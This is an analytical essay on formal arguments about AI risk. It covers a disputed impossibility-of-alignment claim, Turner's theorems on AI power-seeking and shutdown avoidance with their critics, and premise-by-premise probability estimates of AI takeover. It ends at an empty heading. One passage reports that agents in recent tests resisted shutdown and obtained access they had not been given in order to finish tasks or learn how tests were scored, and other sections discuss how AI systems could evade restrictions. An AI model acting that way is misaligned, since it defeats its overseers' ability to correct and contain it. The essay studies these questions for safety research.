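Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, followed Ellen's links to an article in which Landry compares his method to Galois theory, the branch of algebra that explains why some equations have no general formula for their solutions. Christiano said he had read it only lightly and did not intend to go deeper. He judged that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". He added that this judgment might reflect a blind spot among scientists, and that the next step was probably a clearer explanation.

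Most of Christiano's reasons were about the text. Landry wrote that it is "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI is "100% impossible". Christiano thought this much certainty would be exaggerated even in a claim that perpetual motion machines are impossible. The article used the term "IM triple", which he could not find explained there or through Google. It appealed to Rice's theorem and the halting problem, but he found no mathematics that applied them, so he could read them only as an allegory. He also could not find a step that would distinguish building an AI system from having a child, which also has long-term effects that nobody can predict.

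Ellen answered the last point well by pointing out that a child needs the same environment as other people, while an AGI's hardware does not. Landry replied that conservation laws do rule out perpetual motion, and that someone who rejects them has no basis for knowing anything. This does not help his own case much, because physicists have tested those laws for well over a century and nobody has a comparable law about the limits of control. Ellen also argued that a reader with Christiano's habits would have dismissed Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. But Gödel's paper contained a proof that specialists could check.

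Ellen's complaint about double standards is stronger. Christiano had written that it felt to him like avoiding egregious misalignment should be possible, and according to Ellen, readers accepted this at face value. A commenter called Slider also thought Christiano was making an isolated demand for rigor, meaning a strict standard applied only to certain claims. But Christiano had described a feeling about his own research, while Landry claimed certainty, so it was fair to ask more of Landry. Even so, it would be wrong to count Christiano's feeling as evidence that alignment is feasible.

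Ellen later posted a text from 2015 on *reactive devaluation*, which means thinking less of a proposal because of who made it. According to the text, an item on Landry's list of biases, experts receive so many poor messages from outsiders that they are likely to discard good ones too. Ellen offered Christiano's reaction as an example, but it is not a clear one, because an undefined term or a missing derivation would also be a problem in a colleague's paper. Rekrul, a commenter, noted that Christiano often said how useful hard evidence against a current approach would be, so he had some reason to welcome a correct proof. Rekrul also warned Ellen that posting about bias instead of presenting the argument would set off more "crank alarms".

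### What the warning signs are worth

Christiano considered it a red flag to call such an informal argument a "proof". One commenter objected that everyone who discusses a subject talks this way, so the word does not help distinguish bad arguments from good ones. Christiano agreed that people often say "proof" when they mean an argument they expect to be able to turn into one, but he thought Landry's article did not meet even that looser standard.

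The critic who brought up semiconductor factories had read about 50 pages of Landry's articles and found them fairly coherent, though oddly worded and far too confident. They called nonstandard use of words like "proof" "a strong negative signal", because pseudoscientists often write something inscrutable and then insist that nobody has refuted it. Ellen replied that he and Landry had switched to the phrase "formal reasoning". He added that analytic philosophers and engineers who verify software also reason formally without ordinary mathematical notation. A grant investigator had expected to see such notation, and Ellen and Landry had written a response to that expectation.

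Ellen is right that notation is a poor sign of rigor. Euclid wrote his proofs in words, and Yao's paper on the Alignment Trap has plenty of symbols and a false step. Rigor depends on whether author and reader share rules for deciding if a step follows. Software verifiers have such rules, and a machine can apply them. Landry suggested a similar test in a message to Ellen, saying that something is fully knowable if someone can convert it into a computer program that compiles and works correctly. In most programming languages, though, compiling shows only that the code is well formed, and even a proof that compiles in Lean would not show that the premises about factories and evolution are true.

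Credentials are better evidence that an argument is worth reading than that it is correct. Landry has some. Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, read his book on metaphysics and interviewed him about it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported his formal work with a grant of about $170,000. Anders Sandberg, a researcher known at Oxford for learning new fields quickly, worked with him on a mathematical model, and Ellen asked why Sandberg would do that if Landry were a crank. But funders and researchers often back ideas they think will probably fail, if success would matter enough.

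*Length* is weak evidence about whether an argument is true, since some theorems have only long proofs, but a longer argument takes more work to check. Landry's book is 517 pages long and defines words such as "axiom" and "theorem" in its own way. Ellen agreed that it would be a big red flag to insist that alignment researchers work through all of it, and he tried to translate the argument into their terms instead.

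An overconfident tone cannot make a valid step invalid, as Christiano conceded about one of Landry's remarks. Tone matters more when readers have to rely on the author's judgment, as they do for the 500-year estimate, because they can't tell the strong premises from the weak ones if the author is certain of everything.

### The mathematical model

*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for volunteers from the research program AI Safety Camp, says that nobody had yet proved the claim in mathematical notation from realistic premises. Landry had formalized his reasoning in computer programs and "precise analytical language", which other researchers could not readily follow. Over five conversations with Sandberg, he reduced part of this reasoning to a simpler model.

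In Sandberg's description, functions that take in and return strings of bits represent the AGI and the system meant to keep it aligned. Each function has a complexity, roughly the number of logical operations needed to compute it, and a "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly it mixes information. A hash function scrambles its input so well that changing one bit gives a completely different output. Sandberg wanted to know when an alignment system could still make the AGI function produce a desired output.

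For example, suppose one output in a thousand is harmful. If the AGI function only copies its input, even a very simple controller can recognize the inputs that lead to harm. If the function scrambles its input thoroughly, a controller too simple to compute the function can do little better than guess. A theorem along these lines might well be provable.

The theorem's relevance would be harder to establish. A controller that sees an output before it takes effect could block it, so the theorem would have to be about harm that appears only later, in the world. An AGI that runs factories also can't be much like a hash function, because it has to predict what its own actions will do. The critic who had read Landry's articles guessed that the project would end up with something like Rice's theorem, whose premises are too strong for it to be very informative about AI.

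The project aimed to draft at least one paper by April and planned to add the convergence on human extinction later, so even complete success would have covered only the claim about control. In June 2025 Sandberg, Landry and Yampolskiy took part in a three-day workshop at the University of Louisville. The program in *Limits to Control Workshop* included a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Horizon Omega's longer version of the announcement, also titled *Limits to Control Workshop*, lists a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron.

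According to Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review*, the participants wrote a public statement that reliable control eventually becomes impossible in principle as AI systems approach full autonomy. As of December 2026, neither the forthcoming paper nor a theorem about hashiness appears to have come out. Projects stall for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence against the argument. The statement adds little support for the argument, since most of the people who wrote it were already working on limits to control.

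Other researchers have stated limits on alignment in standard mathematical form. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarizes two papers accepted for AAAI 2026, a major AI conference, one of which proves lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment even in favorable conditions. A reader suggested that a model might already learn most of what it needs from its initial training data. The reply was that the bound applies no matter when the model gets the information. The reader answered that training data supplies about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, so some bits are easy to get. They could focus their disagreement on one assumption because the theorem was exact.

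### How well the checking worked

Landry's argument has so far been tested poorly, judged by the conditions for reliable social checking. Its claim is only partly definite. "No AGI can stay safe for 500 years" is clear enough, but Ellen moves between logical and practical impossibility, and no result available today could contradict a prediction about future centuries. Few readers have gone through the individual steps. Ellen did, and he says Sandberg examined the part about control, but the best-known verdict came from someone who had read one article.

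Many AI safety researchers would have liked the argument to be wrong, and one grant investigator warned Ellen that this would keep them from reading it. In the topology dispute, each team had to find the other's mistake to defend its own result, but researchers who doubted Landry could stop reading, so they wrote few detailed refutations.

The argument also has little independent support. Ellen believes that several separate arguments lead to the same conclusion, but he learned most of them from Landry. Hendrycks shares the worry about selection but thinks people can counter it. No one uses the result for anything that would visibly fail if the result were false. One commenter asked for a simulation with many interacting agents, which could partly make up for this because readers could change the assumptions and see whether the machines still crowded people out.

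Critics stated their objections in public, and Ellen answered them at length. He gave up the word "proof" but kept his conclusion. The condition that there be enough readers for the material was the least well met. Sandberg needed eight hours of conversation to understand one simplified model, and Ellen advised others to spend months on the argument. If fifty outsiders each asked a researcher for eight hours, the conversations would take ten working weeks.

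A busy reader therefore need not study an unfamiliar argument in full. But anyone who judges it publicly should say how much they read, quote what they object to, and distinguish declining to read further from calling the argument false. Christiano did most of this, though his guess about the entire scientific community went further than one article could support. Ellen reasonably wished he had added that other researchers might still find the argument worth their time.

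The author has to do more than readers to make the argument easy to find, because the author knows where it is and can save every reader the search. Ellen did not just hand over the formal reasoning, partly because he doubted that skeptics would follow it carefully. The call for volunteers also asked people not to look for flaws until they understood the model, while admitting that it could offer no good evidence beforehand that the effort would be worthwhile. Critics should understand an argument before attacking it, but a careless critic does little damage to a published derivation, and one careful reader can find the step that fails or confirm that the derivation holds. Landry and Ellen could begin with a single claim, such as that selection removes safety mechanisms faster than an AGI can repair them, and publish its assumptions and a small model that anyone can run.

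## Theorems saying that AI systems will seek power

The argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and to stop people from shutting them down also began in ordinary language. Researchers later restated it as theorems, with exact definitions and small models that anyone can check. This made it easier to find where people disagree. Hardly anyone disputes the proofs, but critics question whether the models are enough like real AI systems.

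### The informal claim

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems will seek power, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if survival isn't one of its final goals. Money, energy, computing power and information are also useful for almost any purpose.

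Skeptics replied that people who worry about AI systems seeking power are projecting human drives onto machines. Well-known AI researchers debated the question in 2019 without stating the claim precisely. In the forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Alexander Turner explained that people expected AI systems to seek power but had no formal account of what would cause it. He and his colleagues wanted to provide one.

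### The formal version

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them. Such a process has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy earns the most reward possible. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

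Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, they measure it as follows:

> Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible reward functions, of (the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, minus the reward for s itself)

The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

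The main theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions. There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues compare each one only with its own rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. They say that an action "tends to be optimal" if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favor it as favor the alternative. They prove that this holds when the action leads to more options than the alternative, provided that those options include a copy of the alternative's. They also prove that an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward tends to avoid shutdown, if shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave and the agent could settle elsewhere.

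### Six ways to assign three rewards

A small example from the video game Pac-Man shows how the counting works. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him and the game ends. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in all six possible orders:

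| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. The same is true of any three different rewards, because the largest is equally likely to be at each ending. If 99 endings lay to the right, going right would be best in 99% of the rearrangements.

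The example is a reply to skeptics who suspected that the idea of AI systems seeking power rests on projecting human drives onto them. Pac-Man usually avoids the ghost because being caught leads to only one ending, not because he has a survival instinct.

But four in six is the share of possible goals for which going right is best. It would be the probability that a real agent goes right only if all six orders were equally likely, and developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems do not prove that claim, though it may be true. The example also includes no other people, so going right gives the player power over nobody. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

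Gaining power is not always the best way to reach a goal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is optimal two thirds of the time, because gaining the extra power would usually be a detour.

### The dispute over optimal policies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, told Turner in an online discussion that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. In human evolution, for example, the arrangement of neurons that was best for reproduction would probably have us born knowing an enormous amount, but we can't learn from this how people actually behave. Ngo thought an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, need infinite computing power, and be more like a list of answers than a skill. He also said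 that a new neural network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never develop anything like a goal.

Turner answered that scientists often begin with a simplified problem, such as a spherical cow rolling downhill, and then account for the ways the real case differs that matter. He said he couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he could be sure Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, he argued, if people could already see that shutdown was bad for a clever agent's goals, the agent would notice it too. Ngo replied that some simplified models describe a different phenomenon from the one people want to understand, and that studying them can leave people knowing less.

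Turner later changed his mind. He wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that not listening to him was a serious error that had made Turner's work much less useful. He still found the theorems interesting, but now thought he should have applied them to goals that an agent represents internally and plans with, rather than to reward functions. A reward function is part of the training process, and a trained system need not pursue reward, just as people do not generally try to maximize their number of descendants.

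Another critic, who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper, warned that nobody should cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI alignment. The critic counted about 19 definitions that build on one another, and found no simple description of the environments that the main result covers. If one of Pac-Man's ghosts moved at random, for example, the conditions of the theorems would fail. Turner and colleagues also mention that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to satisfy. The critic also noted that an early version of the paper had a theorem about acquiring resources, while the later version has only a conjecture.

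Turner disagreed with nearly all of this, but agreed that people should not cite the paper as such a proof. He thought the current version was careful enough that the warning was no longer necessary. That version includes the sentence "Our results do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." The critic thought the title could still mislead people, which is a fair concern because many more people see a title than read a conclusion.

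### From optimality to retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from one group of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can redirect it from the first group to the second. More exactly, suppose that every setting that makes the procedure favor group A has n rearrangements that make it favor group B, and that no two of these settings share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many settings make it favor B as make it favor A.

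In the table, two rows favor the ghost. In each, swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's gives a row that favors the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's gives a row that favors the apple. These swaps produce four different rows, twice as many as favor the ghost, so n is 2.

This proof does not require the agent to choose well. An agent that always picked the worst ending would also go right in four of the six cases, because the lowest reward is equally likely to be on any ending. An agent that always went left would not be retargetable, so the theorem would not apply to it. The proof requires only more outcomes on one side and a decision procedure that people can direct toward different outcomes, whereas the earlier proofs made the conclusion seem to depend on near-perfect intelligence.

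This condition also gives critics something more definite to dispute. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the first room, so changing its reward could not make it seek treasure elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably could be redirected this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because people want methods that work for many tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power would grow as AI improves.

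However, the prediction depends on what the rewards are for. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves, and only one of them is down. If the rewards are for the first move itself, an agent that maximizes reward will go down under only one in five rearrangements. If the rewards are instead for where the player ends up much later, and every other first move is fatal, most rearrangements favor going down, because a living player can reach far more places. Turner and Tadepalli draw this distinction, and say that their results are less worrying for systems that people can redirect only from one immediate action to another. Anyone applying the theorem to a real AI system therefore has to know what the system's goals are about, which can't be learned from the theorem.

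### Thorstad's challenges

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks what the theorems would have to prove to support a prediction of catastrophe, such as the one Carlsmith reaches in his six claims. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
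- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he thinks the theorems fall short of it. He raises five challenges:

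1. Premise shifting. Many theorems are about something else, such as keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, and nobody has given a detailed argument from there to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.
2. The wise fool problem. The theorems concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but model their minds with simple tools that psychologists consider inadequate for human thought.
3. Designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although what matters is what those people are likely to build.
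4. Threat durability. Some of the modeled threats may have easy technical fixes.
5. Amorality. The agents in the models have little moral understanding or motivation, so the results may not apply to agents that have more.

The objections about premises and designers are the most serious, because they concern steps that somebody has to supply before the theorems apply to real AI. The wise fool problem is less serious. Economists predict a good deal about clever people from simple models of incentives, and a crude model of an agent's mind may still correctly show what would help it. Thorstad also cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. This shows some understanding of morality, but a system can know that people consider an act wrong and do it anyway. Thorstad accepts that motivation is a separate question, and asks those who predict catastrophe to argue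 for their answer to it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad concentrates on the theorems of Turner and colleagues. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Only harmless activities, such as counting sheep, happen there. If Dreamland had eight possible endings and the rest of the world had two, the best of the ten would be in Dreamland for 80% of rearrangements of the rewards. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would go there and stay.

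A defender could accept this, but then developers might remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much the same and treat them like one shutdown state. Thorstad finds this second answer natural, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that produced the original result. Dreamland is much more useful as a test of the theorems than as a safety proposal, because it shows that the count depends partly on how finely the modeler divides up the world.

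Thorstad's other new objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, each with its own value, 18 of the 24 possible rankings put a crime first, yet he is no more likely to commit a crime than before.

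The example works because people's upbringing makes some values far more likely than others. AI training also favors some values, and the remaining question is which ones. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It said no, for sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. But the situation was imaginary and the answer had no consequences for the model, so it is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act when breaking a rule would help it finish a task.

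Thorstad ends the paper by urging researchers to say what they mean by power, since an agent could seek power in Turner's sense to save the whales. He also doubts that anyone can show that AI will be dangerous while assuming almost nothing about it. He follows the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that very weak assumptions support only a few convergent goals, such as keeping options open and leaving less of the future to chance. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. Thorstad recommends adding assumptions about how a system is built, what it can learn and how people train it. The resulting theorem would cover fewer systems, but they would be more like the ones people build.

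### Tarsney's mixed verdict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state what is right about the informal claim without relying on the reinforcement learning model. The paper uses finite decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. A *lottery* gives a probability to each outcome, and a position in the tree gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries. The agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its goals are random, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants.

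Tarsney compares two positions, X and Y, using four notions of power:

1. X offers every lottery that Y does, and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose X than Y.
2. X extends the range of Y in every direction, as extra money might do for someone with any purpose at all. The agent is then practically certain to choose X.
3. X offers a copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes relabeled, plus at least one more. The agent is then at least as likely to choose X as Y.
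4. X extends such a relabeled copy in every direction. The agent is then more likely to choose X than Y.

Gallow had objected that if power means the ability to get what you want, it is trivial that power is useful. Tarsney admits that the proofs for the first two notions are simple, but thinks the results are still informative. For instance, they imply that an agent may accept some risk to reach a more powerful position. They also apply to survival, as long as a living agent could do nothing and get the same results as a dead one.

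The difficulty is that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power, or by anything else, can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof works with any number of outcomes from three upward. With three, suppose that an agent can do one of two things:

- rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the others; or
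- favor one outcome, giving it a 3/5 chance and each of the others a 1/5 chance.

An agent that is happy with any outcome but one should rule that one out, because this guarantees a good result, while favoring one of the good outcomes gives only a 4/5 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome should favor it, because this gives a 3/5 chance of getting it, compared with 1/2 if the agent rules out another outcome. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict what both agents do. Predicting which option is more likely to be chosen requires knowing something about the agents' goals.

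An agent with *absolute power* is an important exception, because it could bring about any outcome it liked with certainty, and no agent could expect to do better than that. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behavior best when an AI system has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It predicts much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power and seeking power requires sacrifices.

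Tarsney presents this as a partial answer to Thorstad and Gallow, who had found that the claim lacked support, not that it was false. But he leaves open whether real AI systems will have goals that resemble random ones. He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. One agent's power can come at another's expense when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

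### What defenders say in reply

Carlsmith has conceded part of the criticism, calling instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his report and saying he should have explained more clearly how limited the claim was. The claim supports a step from "this system misbehaves in some situations" to "it seeks power in some situations". Predicting what a system will do in the situations it actually meets also requires considering its goals, its abilities, and the drawbacks and opportunities it faces.

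Carlsmith does not think that ordinary human restraint refutes the thesis. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because for most of them it would not be worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. He expects many more agents to take power when it is easy to get. If an AI system could not easily take over the world, he now sees no clean argument that it will seek power in harmful ways, only a list of problems that become more worrying as a takeover gets easier. He thinks something close to the classic argument applies once a system could take over very easily and by many different methods.

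This agrees with Tarsney's result about absolute power, although the two men reached it in different ways. It also makes the argument depend on whether any AI system will ever be in such a position, which none of the theorems address. It does not fully answer Thorstad's objection that he would not rob a bank even if it were easy, because a system with a strong enough aversion to harming people might leave the check where it was.

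Other defenders say that skeptics underrate how much of the world the idea already explains. One was replying to an AI developer who thought that the theory wrongly imagines systems with a single narrow goal, while real models are psychologically much messier. The defender pointed to economics, biology and computer security, where competitors with different aims often end up fighting over the same resources. The comparison makes the thesis more plausible for AI systems that have to compete. It gives weaker support for a system whose developers choose its goals and can retrain it, because rival firms and parasites aren't designed to be helpful.

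### Evidence from working systems

Researchers can now observe how often trained AI systems do these things, which neither a theorem nor an essay can show. In tests during 2025 and 2026, some AI agents interfered with attempts to shut them down, and some gained access to computers or information they had not been given, apparently to finish a task or to learn how a test was scored. None of these systems was optimal, and their developers had tried to make them behave, so the evidence does not depend on assuming optimal policies or random goals. Researchers can also change the instructions and measure how the rate of such behavior changes. The results support the modest claim that some agents treat access and continued operation as means to other ends. They are much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because breaking a rule to finish a task is far less extreme than disempowering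 humanity, and other systems let people shut them down. Training that rewards finished tasks might also have taught the habit directly, without the agent reasoning about what would be useful. Researchers could test for this by checking whether an agent still resists shutdown when staying on would no longer help with its task.

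## When writing an argument formally helps and when it hides what matters

Formalization comes in degrees. For example, people have used a single sentence, numbered premises and mathematical models to express the claim that a very capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal would cause a catastrophe. Each more formal version lets readers check more, but it also makes some questions they might have asked harder to notice.

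The claim that an AI system with the wrong goal could do great harm is easy to understand in ordinary language. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. But nobody can test the claim in this form, because it doesn't specify how wrong the goal is, how capable the system is, or what people could do to stop it, and two readers can agree with it while imagining very different things.

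In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state a more definite version: almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is weak because it covers only unlimited optimization and does not predict how much optimization would be dangerous. The three take no position on whether it is true.

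### Numbered premises

Kovarik and colleagues give four premises for the law:

1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An AI system with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. In the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, because people need their bodies and their environment to survive.
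4. Restrictions on what the system may do will fail by default if it is powerful enough.

To illustrate the premise about restrictions, they imagine a powerful robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone to act on its behalf, build a second robot with no such orders, rub out the chalk, or use a trick its designers did not foresee.

A critic can now accept the first three premises and reject the one about restrictions, which the original sentence never mentioned. But the premises omit the word "slightly" and cover all imperfect goals alike, including those with errors too small to matter.

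In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement of the argument that AGI will lead to ruin, with explicit premises and a conclusion. Jonathan Erhardt's *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (2023) describes the exchange between Chalmers and Eliezer Yudkowsky that followed. Chalmers complained that he saw many relevant considerations but "no clear central chain" of reasoning. Erhardt thought the two had partly talked past each other.

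Rob Bensinger answered Chalmers in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). His argument is about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people can. In short:

1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will want to kill everyone if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake.
2. Without such breakthroughs, they will not value it.
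3. Without such breakthroughs or global coordination, developers will soon make them capable of killing everyone.
4. If breakthroughs and coordination are very unlikely to come in time, then, given the first three premises, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
5. Breakthroughs and coordination are very unlikely to come in time.

Bensinger warned that people who expect ruin came to believe it gradually, in response to many kinds of evidence, and not through a neat deduction. He said the premises were only there to help readers say where they disagree. One reader soon used them this way, asking in a comment on the post whether reasoning as well as people meant as well as one person or all of humanity, and whether that person was average or one in 100,000. Bensinger said he would clarify the post.

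Premise 4 deserves some suspicion because it is the argument's inference written as a premise. Anyone can make any argument valid by adding "if all this is true, then so is my conclusion". This does no harm if readers notice that the added premise needs most of the defense. In Erhardt's own version, one step argues that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is an unreliable way to give agents goals because it resembles another unreliable process. That step is an analogy, even though it is numbered like a step in a deduction. Erhardt admits that some of the steps are not deductively valid and that an essay is sometimes better.

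Numbered claims also help reviewers check a long argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how two reviewers examined separate branches of an argument by Google DeepMind, labeled each objection with the claim it challenged, and then criticized each other's work. The argument's main claim was that a model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the reviewers found that the supporting reasoning covered only harm through scheming, and only when the company used the model internally.

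### What happens when people multiply premises

Many of these premises say that something is likely, so it matters how likely. AI Impacts, in *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, concludes that whether a similar argument succeeds is a quantitative question. After Carlsmith gave probabilities for his six claims in 2021, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gave his own numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

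| Claim | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% |
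| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

The table shows that they disagree most about the difficulty of building safe systems and about humanity losing power. If Carlsmith had used Soares's numbers only for those two, his total would have been about 27%. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking of revising his number for humanity losing power. He later raised his overall estimate above 10%.

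The totals are much less informative than the comparison. Carlsmith reported that his estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and between about 1% and 40% when he tried low and high numbers for each claim.

Soares also objected to the method, because people who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a middling probability. At 50% per step, the total is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple stage fallacy*. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because he already knew the longer version's answer.

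Soares thought the premises were correlated as well. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier claims are true, but people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if those claims had come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, that would suggest that alignment was hard and that institutions were responding badly. Both would make the loss of human control more likely. Carlsmith had listed this problem in his report.

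Six claims also describe only one route to catastrophe, so their product is a lower bound on the total risk. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added only a percentage point or two for such cases, because he thought nearly every story of an AI takeover included most of his claims. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites researchers who instead use *fault trees*, diagrams that show which events must happen together and which are alternatives. Two independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of 9.75%.

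Soares showed that an estimate of risk can depend heavily on which outcome people divide into steps. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. If someone gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that survival probably does not require all three. He thought people need judgment to tell which claims do combine many independent conditions, as does the claim that you will win the lottery and, just afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you.

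The same dispute arose when a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog used five stages to estimate a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused the blogger of the multiple stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated this objection and answered that the estimates already assumed earlier safeguards had failed. The blogger added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms's example shows that stages can also inflate a risk. If people have a 99% chance of surviving each year after superintelligence arrives, they have about a 63% chance of dying within a century. Anyone who estimates a risk in stages should therefore also estimate the chance of survival in stages. If the two totals don't add up to 100%, at least one of the breakdowns is wrong.

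People can also repeat a number without its definition. Carlsmith gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build systems that are very capable, make plans and understand what power over people would bring. The other 20% came mainly from the possibility that more specialized systems would do most jobs well enough. One critic took the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents at all, and complained that it was too low.

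### Premises for the skeptics, and for everyone on a podcast

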